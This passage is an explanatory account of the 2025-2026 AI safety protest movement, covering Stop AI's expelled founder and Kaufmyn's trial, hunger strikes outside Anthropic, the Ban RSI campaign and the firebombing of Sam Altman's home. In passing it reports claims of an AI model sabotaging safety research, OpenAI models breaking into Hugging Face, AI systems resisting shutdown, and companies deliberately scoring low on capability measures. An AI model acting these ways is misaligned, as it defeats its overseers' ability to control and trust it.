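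Kirchner came back later that day and asked for access to the group's money. Hall refused, and alleges that Kirchner then hit him several times in the head. In a statement reproduced in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Stop AI said that Kirchner accepted responsibility when other members met him after the alleged assault. Hall says Kirchner apologised but also told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me." Members called the San Francisco police, worried about what he might do, but nothing came of the call. They expelled him and for a few days tried to handle the matter privately.

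Early on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He was due in court that day and did not appear, so Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. Members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. His bicycle and camping gear were gone, but he had left his laptop and phone. They called the police again and warned several AI companies that they did not know where he was and that he might be dangerous.

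OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that day. According to an internal message first reported by WIRED and quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been on site before. On 22 November Stop AI publicly described the assault and disavowed Kirchner. It said his behaviour had made the victim fear he might get a weapon and use it against people who work on superintelligence.

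Little of this is proven beyond the bench warrant, the lockdown and Kirchner's post, which are matters of record. Hall alleges the assault. Kaufmyn did not see it, but she went with him to the hospital, where doctors examined him for concussion. Hall is also the only source for the remark about nonviolence. Goldman reported that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", but Stop AI's members told Morgan that they knew of no specific threat. Police also responded to an emergency call about a man making threats near one of the offices, and City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, noted that it was unclear whether this was Kirchner. The same article stated that Kirchner had wanted the group's money to buy a weapon, whereas Stop AI's own statement says only that the victim feared he might get one.

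No attack followed. Hall spent weeks searching the hills and alleys of the Bay Area, worried that Kirchner would hurt someone else or come to harm himself. Kirchner was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. At a press conference that morning, she asked him on the livestream to get in touch. No sighting of him has become public since, and he has not presented his side in court.

### What the group's safeguards did

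Stop AI had a stated rule of nonviolence, a leader who controlled the funds, and members willing to report a friend. These safeguards worked reasonably well in the crisis. Hall did not hand over the money, the group expelled a founder within days, and members called the police twice and warned possible targets themselves. A group that cared mostly about its reputation might have kept quiet, especially two weeks before a trial it wanted to use for publicity.

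The warning signs had appeared well before then. Friends knew that Kirchner was under great strain and kept thinking that AI would kill his sister. Kaufmyn could tell that he was "really depressed", but found him too guarded to help. He still remained one of the group's public faces. A press notice quoted by Techdirt listed him as a speaker on the courthouse steps for the morning he vanished, although Stop AI may have sent it out before the alleged assault. Once the members had expelled him, they had no way to keep track of him, though they were the people most likely to notice a further change in him.

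The group's case for nonviolence may also have been a weakness. Its website recommended nonviolence largely because it works, and quickly. Hall recalls Kirchner complaining about the movement's slow progress. Someone who rejects violence because peaceful methods are faster has less reason to avoid it when those methods turn out to be slow, particularly if he thinks everyone has three years left to live. This is a guess about Kirchner's reasoning, since he has not explained himself.

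Stop AI also enforces its rule online. When the man later accused of attacking Altman's home asked on the group's public forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, he got a firm yes.

### The argument over the group's rhetoric

Critics blamed the way Stop AI talked. City Journal described a protest at which someone dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. It also quoted Kirchner as saying that OpenAI's executives should face charges for the "attempted murder of eight billion people", and that members didn't care about their criminal records because "we're all going to be dead soon." The article argued that such language gives a disaffected young man a moral reason to act on violent fantasies, though it credited the group with alerting the police. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic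 talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. She counted the November lockdown among the warning signs.

Some people close to Stop AI partly agreed. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, said publicly that Kirchner had suffered a mental health crisis, and told activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Hall had wanted to soften the message before any of this happened.

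Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that oppose AI. He recommends engaging with them, because people whose concerns go unheard can grow more extreme. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do."

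The critics are probably right that the slogans made Kirchner's distress worse. He constantly told himself, and heard from his friends, that everyone he loved was about to die. But the other members heard the same message, and they called the police. *City Journal* went too far in calling him "an actual would-be assassin", since he is not known to have had a weapon or approached a target after he disappeared. One man's breakdown is also weak evidence for a general claim about the effects of rhetoric, because nobody can tell how he would have fared without it.

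### Trial, verdict and jail

Kirchner's disappearance damaged the courtroom plan. Members said the Altman subpoena lapsed because he missed the hearing on it, according to *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported instead that the subpoena was quashed in December. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

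On 4 December 2025 police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters, which a judge had ordered him to stay away from, and the county jail held him without bond. The trial, due to start the next day, was postponed to 29 January and then postponed again. Kaufmyn eventually went before a jury alone. About twenty supporters came to her press conference on the opening day, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to respond to the group's emailed invitation.

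Her lawyers did get one eminent witness, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had advised on the 2023 pause letter. On 9 June 2026 the District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted her on all four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. It is unclear whether Judge Michael Begert formally instructed them on necessity. If so, they rejected the defence; otherwise, they had little to decide except whether she had sat in front of the door, which she admitted. Kaufmyn said she was surprised that they found her guilty on all four counts after hearing Russell, and that the verdict made her "disappointed in humans."

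Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds, as Mishaan explained in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. On the remaining charges, Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and got 14 days, of which she would serve seven. She was also fined, but could work off the fines with 128 hours of community service. The court ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order Mishaan planned to challenge.

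She went to jail on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as the first person believed to have been jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already been held in the same jail awaiting trial, so the description is true only of people serving a sentence. Her sentence attracted far more attention than the trial had, including coverage as far away as Israel and an interview from jail on the American news programme Democracy Now!. For a group that wanted publicity, the conviction may have been more useful than an unnoticed acquittal, though the stories were mostly about a 69-year-old going to jail and included little about the evidence on AI.

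Reichstadter was still awaiting trial in February 2026, and when Kaufmyn was sentenced, no other member had stood trial in San Francisco. His status in the group is unclear. Morgan reported that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, shortly before his hunger strike at Anthropic, while Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed him. A few weeks later he spoke beside Kaufmyn at the group's press conference on the steps of City Hall.

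### A broader message and a new target

After Kirchner disappeared, Stop AI spent some months trying to work out how to prevent a repeat. Members of Extinction Rebellion, the climate group known for mass civil disobedience, mentored the group and taught it what they call "regenerative culture", a practice of looking after fellow activists. Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a lantern vigil outside San Francisco City Hall, where a speaker asked the crowd to pray for every human life, including those of AI company employees. By April 2026 five people shared the group's leadership.

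It also began to talk about surveillance, autonomous weapons, job losses and the resources AI consumes. "We don't want the message to be all doom," Kaufmyn told Morgan. In *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, her interview from jail with Democracy Now!, she mentioned extinction first but spent longer on the war in Gaza, surveillance and jobs. Some violent imagery remains. At the press conference before her trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a loosely affiliated nonprofit called Evitable, said the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads."

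The group continued to plan protests at company headquarters in the spring, but by the time of her sentencing Kaufmyn said it was turning to the city's legislators, "the ones that need to stop those companies." That brings Stop AI closer to PauseAI's approach, although PauseAI seeks a global treaty. Kaufmyn hoped to start with the president of the city's board of supervisors, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from her days as a union organiser at City College.

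## Hunger strikes and the 2026 protests at Anthropic

Around the start of September 2025, while Stop AI's members awaited trial over the blockades at OpenAI, one of the group's founders, Guido Reichstadter, began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His protest broke no law and endangered only himself. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to develop AI more safely, and many people from the AI safety movement work there. In November 2026, protesters returned to the headquarters in much larger numbers, and another man began a hunger strike.

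### Two strikes in September 2025

TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that Reichstadter delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to stop developing frontier AI. In a longer statement, published on LessWrong in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop, repair the harm they had already done, and do everything they could to end the race. He also urged everyone else who understood the danger to "act as if this emergency is real."

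Reichstadter's example inspired Michaël Trazzi, the filmmaker who later screened his documentary in the British Parliament, to begin a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. By mid-September, The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025) reported that three men were taking part. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did the same. He told Dazed he had looked for a step that Hassabis could realistically take or promise within a few weeks. According to Trazzi's posts, a close colleague passed his letter to Hassabis.

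Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, but Morgan reported that neither company responded. The London strike ended first. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days on only vitamins and electrolytes, while Anthropic was still developing frontier AI. Within a few months, Hassabis backed a pause in principle, which is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but no evidence links this to the strike.

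Some people on LessWrong wondered why Reichstadter had picked Anthropic. One participant agreed that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and that, at first glance, protesting outside the most reckless one would make more sense. But an appeal to conscience probably has a better chance with people who already believe AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic employs a lot of them.

### The campaign to ban self-improving AI

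Trazzi turned from fasting to organising marches. In March 2026 his group, Stop the AI Race, rallied at Anthropic and then marched to the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Futurism, he told reporters that the danger lay in AI that "can automate AI research." He later claimed that the march was the largest AI safety protest in US history.

By autumn, recursive self-improvement had become a more immediate worry. In September, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reported that researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI considered their companies close to it. One OpenAI employee described AI systems that ran experiments under human direction and corrected much of their own work. In early November METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a study that Anthropic had commissioned. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much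 in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) called recursive self-improvement a speculative concept and pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors. That is a fair reason to doubt the precise figures, but Anthropic had told investors much the same thing in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO).

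A campaign called Ban RSI formed around one demand. Its *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7* proposes prohibiting large AI companies from using any AI more powerful than today's to help with AI research, ideally under an international treaty. Companies would have to build safeguards into stronger models so that they refuse such work, even for the company's own staff, much as current models refuse to help with hacking. Testers would then try to break those safeguards. Stronger models could still monitor other AI systems and do safety research that clearly didn't make AI more powerful.

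This is a much smaller demand than PauseAI's. The organisers say progress would continue at its "current brisk pace" and the ban would only stop it from getting faster. That offers little to anyone who thinks the current pace is too dangerous, and the organisers agree that a full, coordinated pause would be better. They present the ban as an easier first step, and say companies should not race up to the edge of superhuman AI because nobody knows where that edge is.

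The ban would be hard to enforce because a company that controls a model can remove its safeguards, so outsiders would need to see what happens inside the company. The exception for safety research is also difficult to define, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful. The organisers suggest using a published index of model capabilities to draw the line, but admit that this works only if companies don't deliberately score low.

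The protesters respond to the objection that China would carry on by saying that somebody has to move first. They also say that China can easily steal American progress, and claim that a small startup took just 12 hours to break into Anthropic's internal messaging.

### The statement of 18 November

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.

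The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which wrote the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, also organised this statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in the CAIS newsletter, *AISN #86*, that CAIS led it, and the statement lists CAIS email addresses as its contacts. However, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that CAIS joined a coalition in signing.

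The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its own announcement about the CAIS statement on the same day, titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). It links to the statement, which two of FLI's founders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed. The announcement quotes a line about the need to "curb Anthropic's political influence" that is missing from the published statement, probably because FLI was working from an earlier draft.

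Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, set out the three charges that CAIS made in support of the statement:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

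The first charge is easy to check against the prospectus. In passages reproduced in Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives*, Anthropic describes Claude's part in building its successors as "one of the most significant structural advantages in frontier intelligence." Elsewhere in the prospectus, it mentions concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and expects those risks to grow as AI takes over more AI research. The critics object to the company presenting the cause of these risks as a strength. The warning alone isn't hypocrisy, because a prospectus has to disclose risks.

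The heads of PauseAI Global, PauseAI US, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, a persistent critic of the ideas behind the AI safety movement. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The text reflects these disagreements in that it doesn't mention extinction or call for a law, pause or ban. It calls only for people to reject what it describes as Anthropic's attempt to amass power.

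By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, but it had no visible effect on investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest IPO ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

### The rally and the blockade

Ban RSI held its rally outside Anthropic at 11 a.m. on the day of the offering. The organisers wanted the news to be about more than profit, and said they chose Anthropic because it had invested the most in self-improvement and had pushed its competitors to do the same. They asked people to bring one other person and a sign reading "PAGE 32", the page of the prospectus with the warning about existential risk.

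Just over a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters after its IPO. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) described them as AI researchers and community members. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he had accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." Protesters also gathered in New York that day (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026).

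The blockade came after most of the crowd had gone home. By half past two, Pho had seen police handcuff four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors of the lobby. Officers then formed a wall in front of the entrance while Stop AI's supporters walked around the building with signs. A police lieutenant said the four would be released with a ticket and a court date, Pho reported. Stop AI had used the same tactic before at other locations. The blockade took up a good share of the coverage, and KQED put the four arrests in its headline.

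### Why Raemon joined the protest

Raemon, a LessWrong writer, was a less likely protester than Reichstadter. He had tried for years to engage with Anthropic's case on its merits, and he still thinks Amodei has real convictions. The evening before the rally, he explained why he was going anyway in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (Raemon, 2026).

As Raemon understood it, partly from talking to employees, Anthropic planned to race to the most capable AI that people can still align, stop there, and use that AI to put the world in a safer position, rather than align a vast superintelligence directly. He did not rule this out completely, and could imagine it working.

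He expects it to fail because he thinks Anthropic greatly underestimates how hard alignment is and overestimates its own ability to find the edge and stop at the right moment. Startup founders are notoriously optimistic about their plans, which usually does little harm because a company that misses its goal may still produce something valuable. He considers a mistake of that size unacceptable in Anthropic's case.

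Raemon also objects to Anthropic's influence on other AI companies and politicians. He suspects that OpenAI would pursue self-improvement less eagerly if Anthropic were less eager too. He might have accepted Anthropic's strategy if the company had used its position to argue for strong laws, but he thinks it has steered politicians towards weak ones.

He expected employees to reply that they know alignment is hard and work on it constantly. He answered that a problem can be hard, or it can be "so hard that Anthropic's strategy is fundamentally unworkable and misguided." While others want the staff to quit, Raemon asked employees to use their time and social capital to argue with their leaders, or to persuade politicians to pass laws that would stop every company from pursuing self-improvement.

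The only reply within the first hour or so expressed doubt that he could convince anyone without evidence that Claude itself was misaligned. The commenter wrote that, to an outsider, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked like the model that sabotages safety research. The commenter compared the task to warning a player in a rigged game of doors. Each time the player opens a door and finds no tiger, he grows surer that there isn't one, although the host has hidden it. This is a serious problem for the whole movement, because most people will find a model's good behaviour reassuring, even though it proves little about stronger systems.

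### What Anthropic says

Anthropic acknowledges the danger. In a September essay that FLI quoted, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all." According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that month that the world would benefit from "a lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. According to the prospectus, the company is considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep humans in control of frontier development.

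Many Anthropic employees have backed the general idea. In July, employees of frontier developers published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. The list of signatories copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 names, including 533 Anthropic employees.

The two sides' stated positions are fairly close. Ban RSI says it isn't asking any company to pause alone, and Anthropic says it would like an arrangement that covers everyone. One difference is that the spokesperson talked about releasing models, while recursive self-improvement happens inside a company before it releases anything. The two sides also differ on what Anthropic should do in the meantime. Ban RSI wants it to announce now that it plans to refrain from self-improvement, while Anthropic has told investors that the practice is "continuously accelerating" its development.

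### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Four days after the rally, Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He had already demonstrated at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months. He listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them came true:

1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product. It must explain why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources or resist shutdown, and how long researchers have discussed extinction. It must also mention the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.
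2. Anthropic stops researching, developing and training AI, and spends 80% or more of its cash and revenue to promote a treaty between two countries.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within its borders.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human cognition.
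6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past limits he has set for himself.

Anthropic could easily meet only the first condition. The second would end its business, and the next two depend on governments. The fifth and eighth let Callender stop when he judges it right, so this is not a fast to the death, though he has said he could go 40 days or more. If Anthropic added the warning, he would take the same demand to OpenAI.

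A second protester, Sky Parker, joined on the second day for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. Callender says he talked with several Anthropic employees and found them sympathetic, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, asked the company for comment and got no immediate response.

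Press reports disagree about how long Callender has gone without food. He posted his first update on 23 November and called 26 November day four, so Davis correctly counted 27 November as day five. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (TechSpot and Ferreira, 2026), published the same day, put him on day three, probably because it relied on a two-day-old update. He was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, when Pho reported on him. If he has continued, 5 December is day thirteen.

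### Persuasion or coercion

The 2025 strikes had already started an argument about how a hunger strike could work. In response to *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic described two ways. A strike can draw public attention, because accepting so much suffering may lead other people to update their beliefs, or it can coerce the target into giving in. The critic ruled out coercion and thought the strike was highly unlikely to draw attention, since AI safety was nowhere near being a public issue and Anthropic wasn't the most famous offender.

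The critic was right about coercion. A hunger strike puts most pressure on an opponent who would take the blame for a death, such as a government that holds the striker in prison. Anthropic has no such responsibility for a man on the pavement, and in 2025 it simply waited. Callender seems to hope for some pressure of this kind. Ferreira quoted him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go beyond 40 days. That could embarrass a newly listed company, but hardly enough to make it abandon the work behind a $1.5 trillion valuation.

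The prediction about attention looks worse in hindsight. The national technology press covered both strikes, and by autumn 2026 extinction from AI was a public issue, though the strikes had little to do with that. The effect of the attention is less clear. A hunger strike is good evidence that the striker is sincere, which should matter to people who suspect that the movement doesn't believe its own warnings, but it isn't evidence that those warnings are true.

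The critic also feared imitation, arguing in the same comment under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* that attention from the striker's own community would encourage others to harm themselves for the same reward. The critic reported the post to the moderators. Reichstadter's strike did inspire Trazzi's within days. When Dazed asked whether more people would risk their bodies or freedom, Trazzi replied, "That's the goal," but so far few have. Another reader in the thread was undecided about hunger strikes but thought that effective altruists were "way too quick to conclude that they're not useful."

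### How few go further

In a report of 2 December, Pho asked whether the movement was ready for drastic measures. The turnout that autumn suggests that most of it isn't. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in September, and more than 1,000 signed the statement in November. About a hundred protested outside Anthropic. Police arrested four, and one man is on an open-ended hunger strike. The differences are large, but these are not all the same people or in the same country, so the figures don't measure how many supporters drop out at each step.

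Some advocates expect more AI safety campaigners to turn to direct action. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a familiar sequence in which campaigners raise the alarm, are ignored, hold demonstrations and finally take direct action, as the German climate movement Ende Gelände did. The AI safety movement has now been through all of these stages, but hardly anyone in it has taken direct action. Fear of arrest or hunger must be part of the reason. Raemon's post points to another reason, that people who are certain of the danger may still think they do more good by talking to politicians or Anthropic employees than by protesting in a doorway.

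The autumn's protesters are turning to the state government. Callender has asked Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom's office and demand a special legislative session on recursive self-improvement, and Ban RSI will hold its next rally at the State Capitol in Sacramento on 7 December.

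## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and the movement's response

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges. He had belonged to PauseAI's public chat server for about two years, so people soon argued over whether the AI safety movement had helped cause the attack.

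### What prosecutors allege

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's affidavit of 13 April, alleges that surveillance cameras recorded Moreno-Gama at both the house and the headquarters. At the headquarters, he allegedly tried to break in and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

Police say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document in three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. The second discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

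He allegedly also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example and show he was sincere. Whoever wrote the document seems to have agreed with sceptics that the movement's restraint showed a lack of conviction, and to have treated violence as proof of belief.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eleven state charges, eight related to the house and three to the headquarters. The attempted murder counts concern Altman and a security guard, according to Global News (2026). The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026) reported that Altman was at home, but Newsday (2026) reported that officials had not said whether he was. The state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life.

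Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges. Attempting to destroy property by fire or explosives carries five to twenty years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm carries up to ten. The "firearm" is the incendiary device, which counts as one under the statute. State prosecutors separately allege that he brought a gun from Texas.

Some coverage described the case as domestic terrorism. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), however, U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat it that way if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Neither of the two federal charges is a terrorism offence.

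### The defence's account

Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She said he had a history of autism and mental illness and accused prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to please a billionaire. His parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment and that he had never been arrested before. He worked at a pizzeria and attended community college.

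Attempted murder, the most serious charge, requires an intent to kill and a direct step towards doing so in California, even if nobody is hurt, as was the case here. The case therefore depends heavily on what Moreno-Gama intended. His mental state could matter a great deal, because California allows a defendant to use evidence of a mental disorder to argue that he never formed the required intent. The alleged document would clearly make that argument harder.

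Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported that Ward gave more detail at a bail hearing in May. She said the suspect had sought help for problems including psychosis, had been seeing a psychiatrist since February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, replied that he had planned the attack for weeks and that it was "frankly luck" that nobody died. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over.

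Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but kept him in custody after finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. These conclusions are compatible because someone can be psychotic and still plan for weeks.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins had gone further than her prosecutor. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quotes her as saying that there was no evidence of mental health problems and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be." Her claim about his mental health looks weaker since 8 July, when the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for mental health diversion, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Diversion would suspend the state case while he received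 treatment, and the court could dismiss the charges if he completed it. Ward, who attributed the attack to acute psychosis, said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now.

### Where the case stands

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. The preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, was moved to 19 August after he asked for more time. The press does not seem to have reported what happened there. In the federal case, he first appeared in court on 1 May, and a magistrate judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 12 May. No federal plea has become public.

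Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that investigators wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call gives police a reason to look for her, but it is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

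### The shooting two days later

Early on Sunday 12 April, someone fired at Altman's home from a passing car. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested two people, aged 25 and 23. According to The Next Web, the District Attorney's office said it had no evidence connecting the shooting to the firebomb.

The same article argued that the timing made the distinction "feel academic," and it may well have felt that way to Altman's family. But no motive for the shooting is publicly known and nothing published ties it to AI, so counting it as a second attack by frightened AI activists is a guess.

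### What PauseAI and Stop AI knew of him

PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. He attended no events, took part in no campaigns and had no role in the group. A moderator warned him once about a message that seemed ambiguous. PauseAI did not identify that message, which may or may not have been his 3 December 2025 post that Goldman quoted: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

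His contact with Stop AI was even briefer. He joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When the answer was a firm yes, he stopped posting. Stop AI dated the exchange to several months before the attack.

Both organisations giving these accounts have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, but investigators could check most of the details against the servers' records. If the accounts are accurate, neither group recruited him or knew of a plan. The number of messages he posted is a poor measure of the groups' influence, because someone who posts 34 times in two years may have read thousands of other people's messages. Nobody has published an account of what he read, on the servers or elsewhere.

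His lawyer, Ward, also told reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures to address the danger of AI", according to Newsday, but she did not say where.

### Condemnation and disclosure

PauseAI, Stop AI and OpenAI all condemned the attack. PauseAI wished Altman and his family safety and peace, and said that violence against anyone was contrary to everything it stood for. Stop AI said on X that its current leaders were "deeply committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements," and in the same post distanced itself from its two founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter. OpenAI thanked the police and, in a statement carried by CNN (2026), said there was no place for violence against anyone, regardless of which "side of the debate they belong to." It also welcomed good-faith debate. Altman welcomed valid criticism of his work in a blog post, according to Bloomberg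 Government.

Condemning a firebombing is easy for an organisation, so the details each group volunteered are more informative. PauseAI published the number of messages the suspect had posted, the warning, and an embarrassing admission that one of its moderators had begun deleting the suspect's posts. Stop AI disclosed a question it could have kept private, although the answer also reflected well on the group.

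The statements differed more over what the attack meant for the movement. PauseAI accused a few commentators of using it to make all AI safety advocates look like extremists. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who learned of the attack when she landed in Washington for her group's demonstration, told Goldman that she felt "really smeared" by the connection. Some Stop AI members also grew anxious about the association. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of apocalyptic rhetoric, singled out Eliezer Yudkowsky and said nobody should be surprised when such talk drives someone to extreme action. Yudkowsky wrote his own essay after the attack.

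Weiss-Blatt's complaint and PauseAI's answer can both be partly true. A warning that everyone may soon die will frighten some people who are already unwell, so campaigners have a reason to think about how they talk to frightened people and what they do when one of them seems to be in trouble. But this doesn't make the warning false, or make the person who gives it responsible for a crime they condemned in advance.

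### Whether a peaceful group makes violence less likely

PauseAI argued that it makes attacks less likely by giving frightened people a peaceful outlet. It said the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone." This is plausible, but PauseAI offered no evidence for it.

Moreno-Gama's case is a poor test. The outlet was available to him for two years, but he never used more than the chat server. Supporters of PauseAI can say that he was the kind of isolated person it had in mind and that a local group might have helped him, while critics can say that the outlet fails to attract the people who most need it. A public chat server may even do harm, since it can expose a lonely person to a steady stream of alarming messages without giving him any friends. If the defence is right about the psychosis, he needed treatment more than activism, though people who saw him every week might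 have noticed that he was getting worse.

Kirchner's case also fits the theory poorly, but for a different reason. He allegedly gave up on nonviolence while surrounded by friends who were committed to it. Those friends did notice and raise the alarm, so a group may be more useful for detecting danger than for calming people down.

Attacks are too rare for counting them to settle the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 very frightened people would attack someone in a given year. A group of 10,000 such people would then average one attack every ten years, or one every twenty if membership halved the risk. A few years with no attacks, or with one, would be consistent with either rate.

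Researchers would have to study something more common, such as threats or people's willingness to excuse violence. They could interview people when they first contact a group and again a year later, then compare those who became active with those who stopped participating. PauseAI's claim would gain support if active members became less willing to excuse violence while equally frightened people outside the group did not. The claim would weaken if members became more willing the longer they stayed, or if attackers repeatedly turned out to have real roles in such groups. However, calmer people may be more likely to join a local chapter in the first place, which would bias the comparison. A fairer test would use differences that have little to do with temperament, such as whether someone's city happened to have a chapter when they first became worried.

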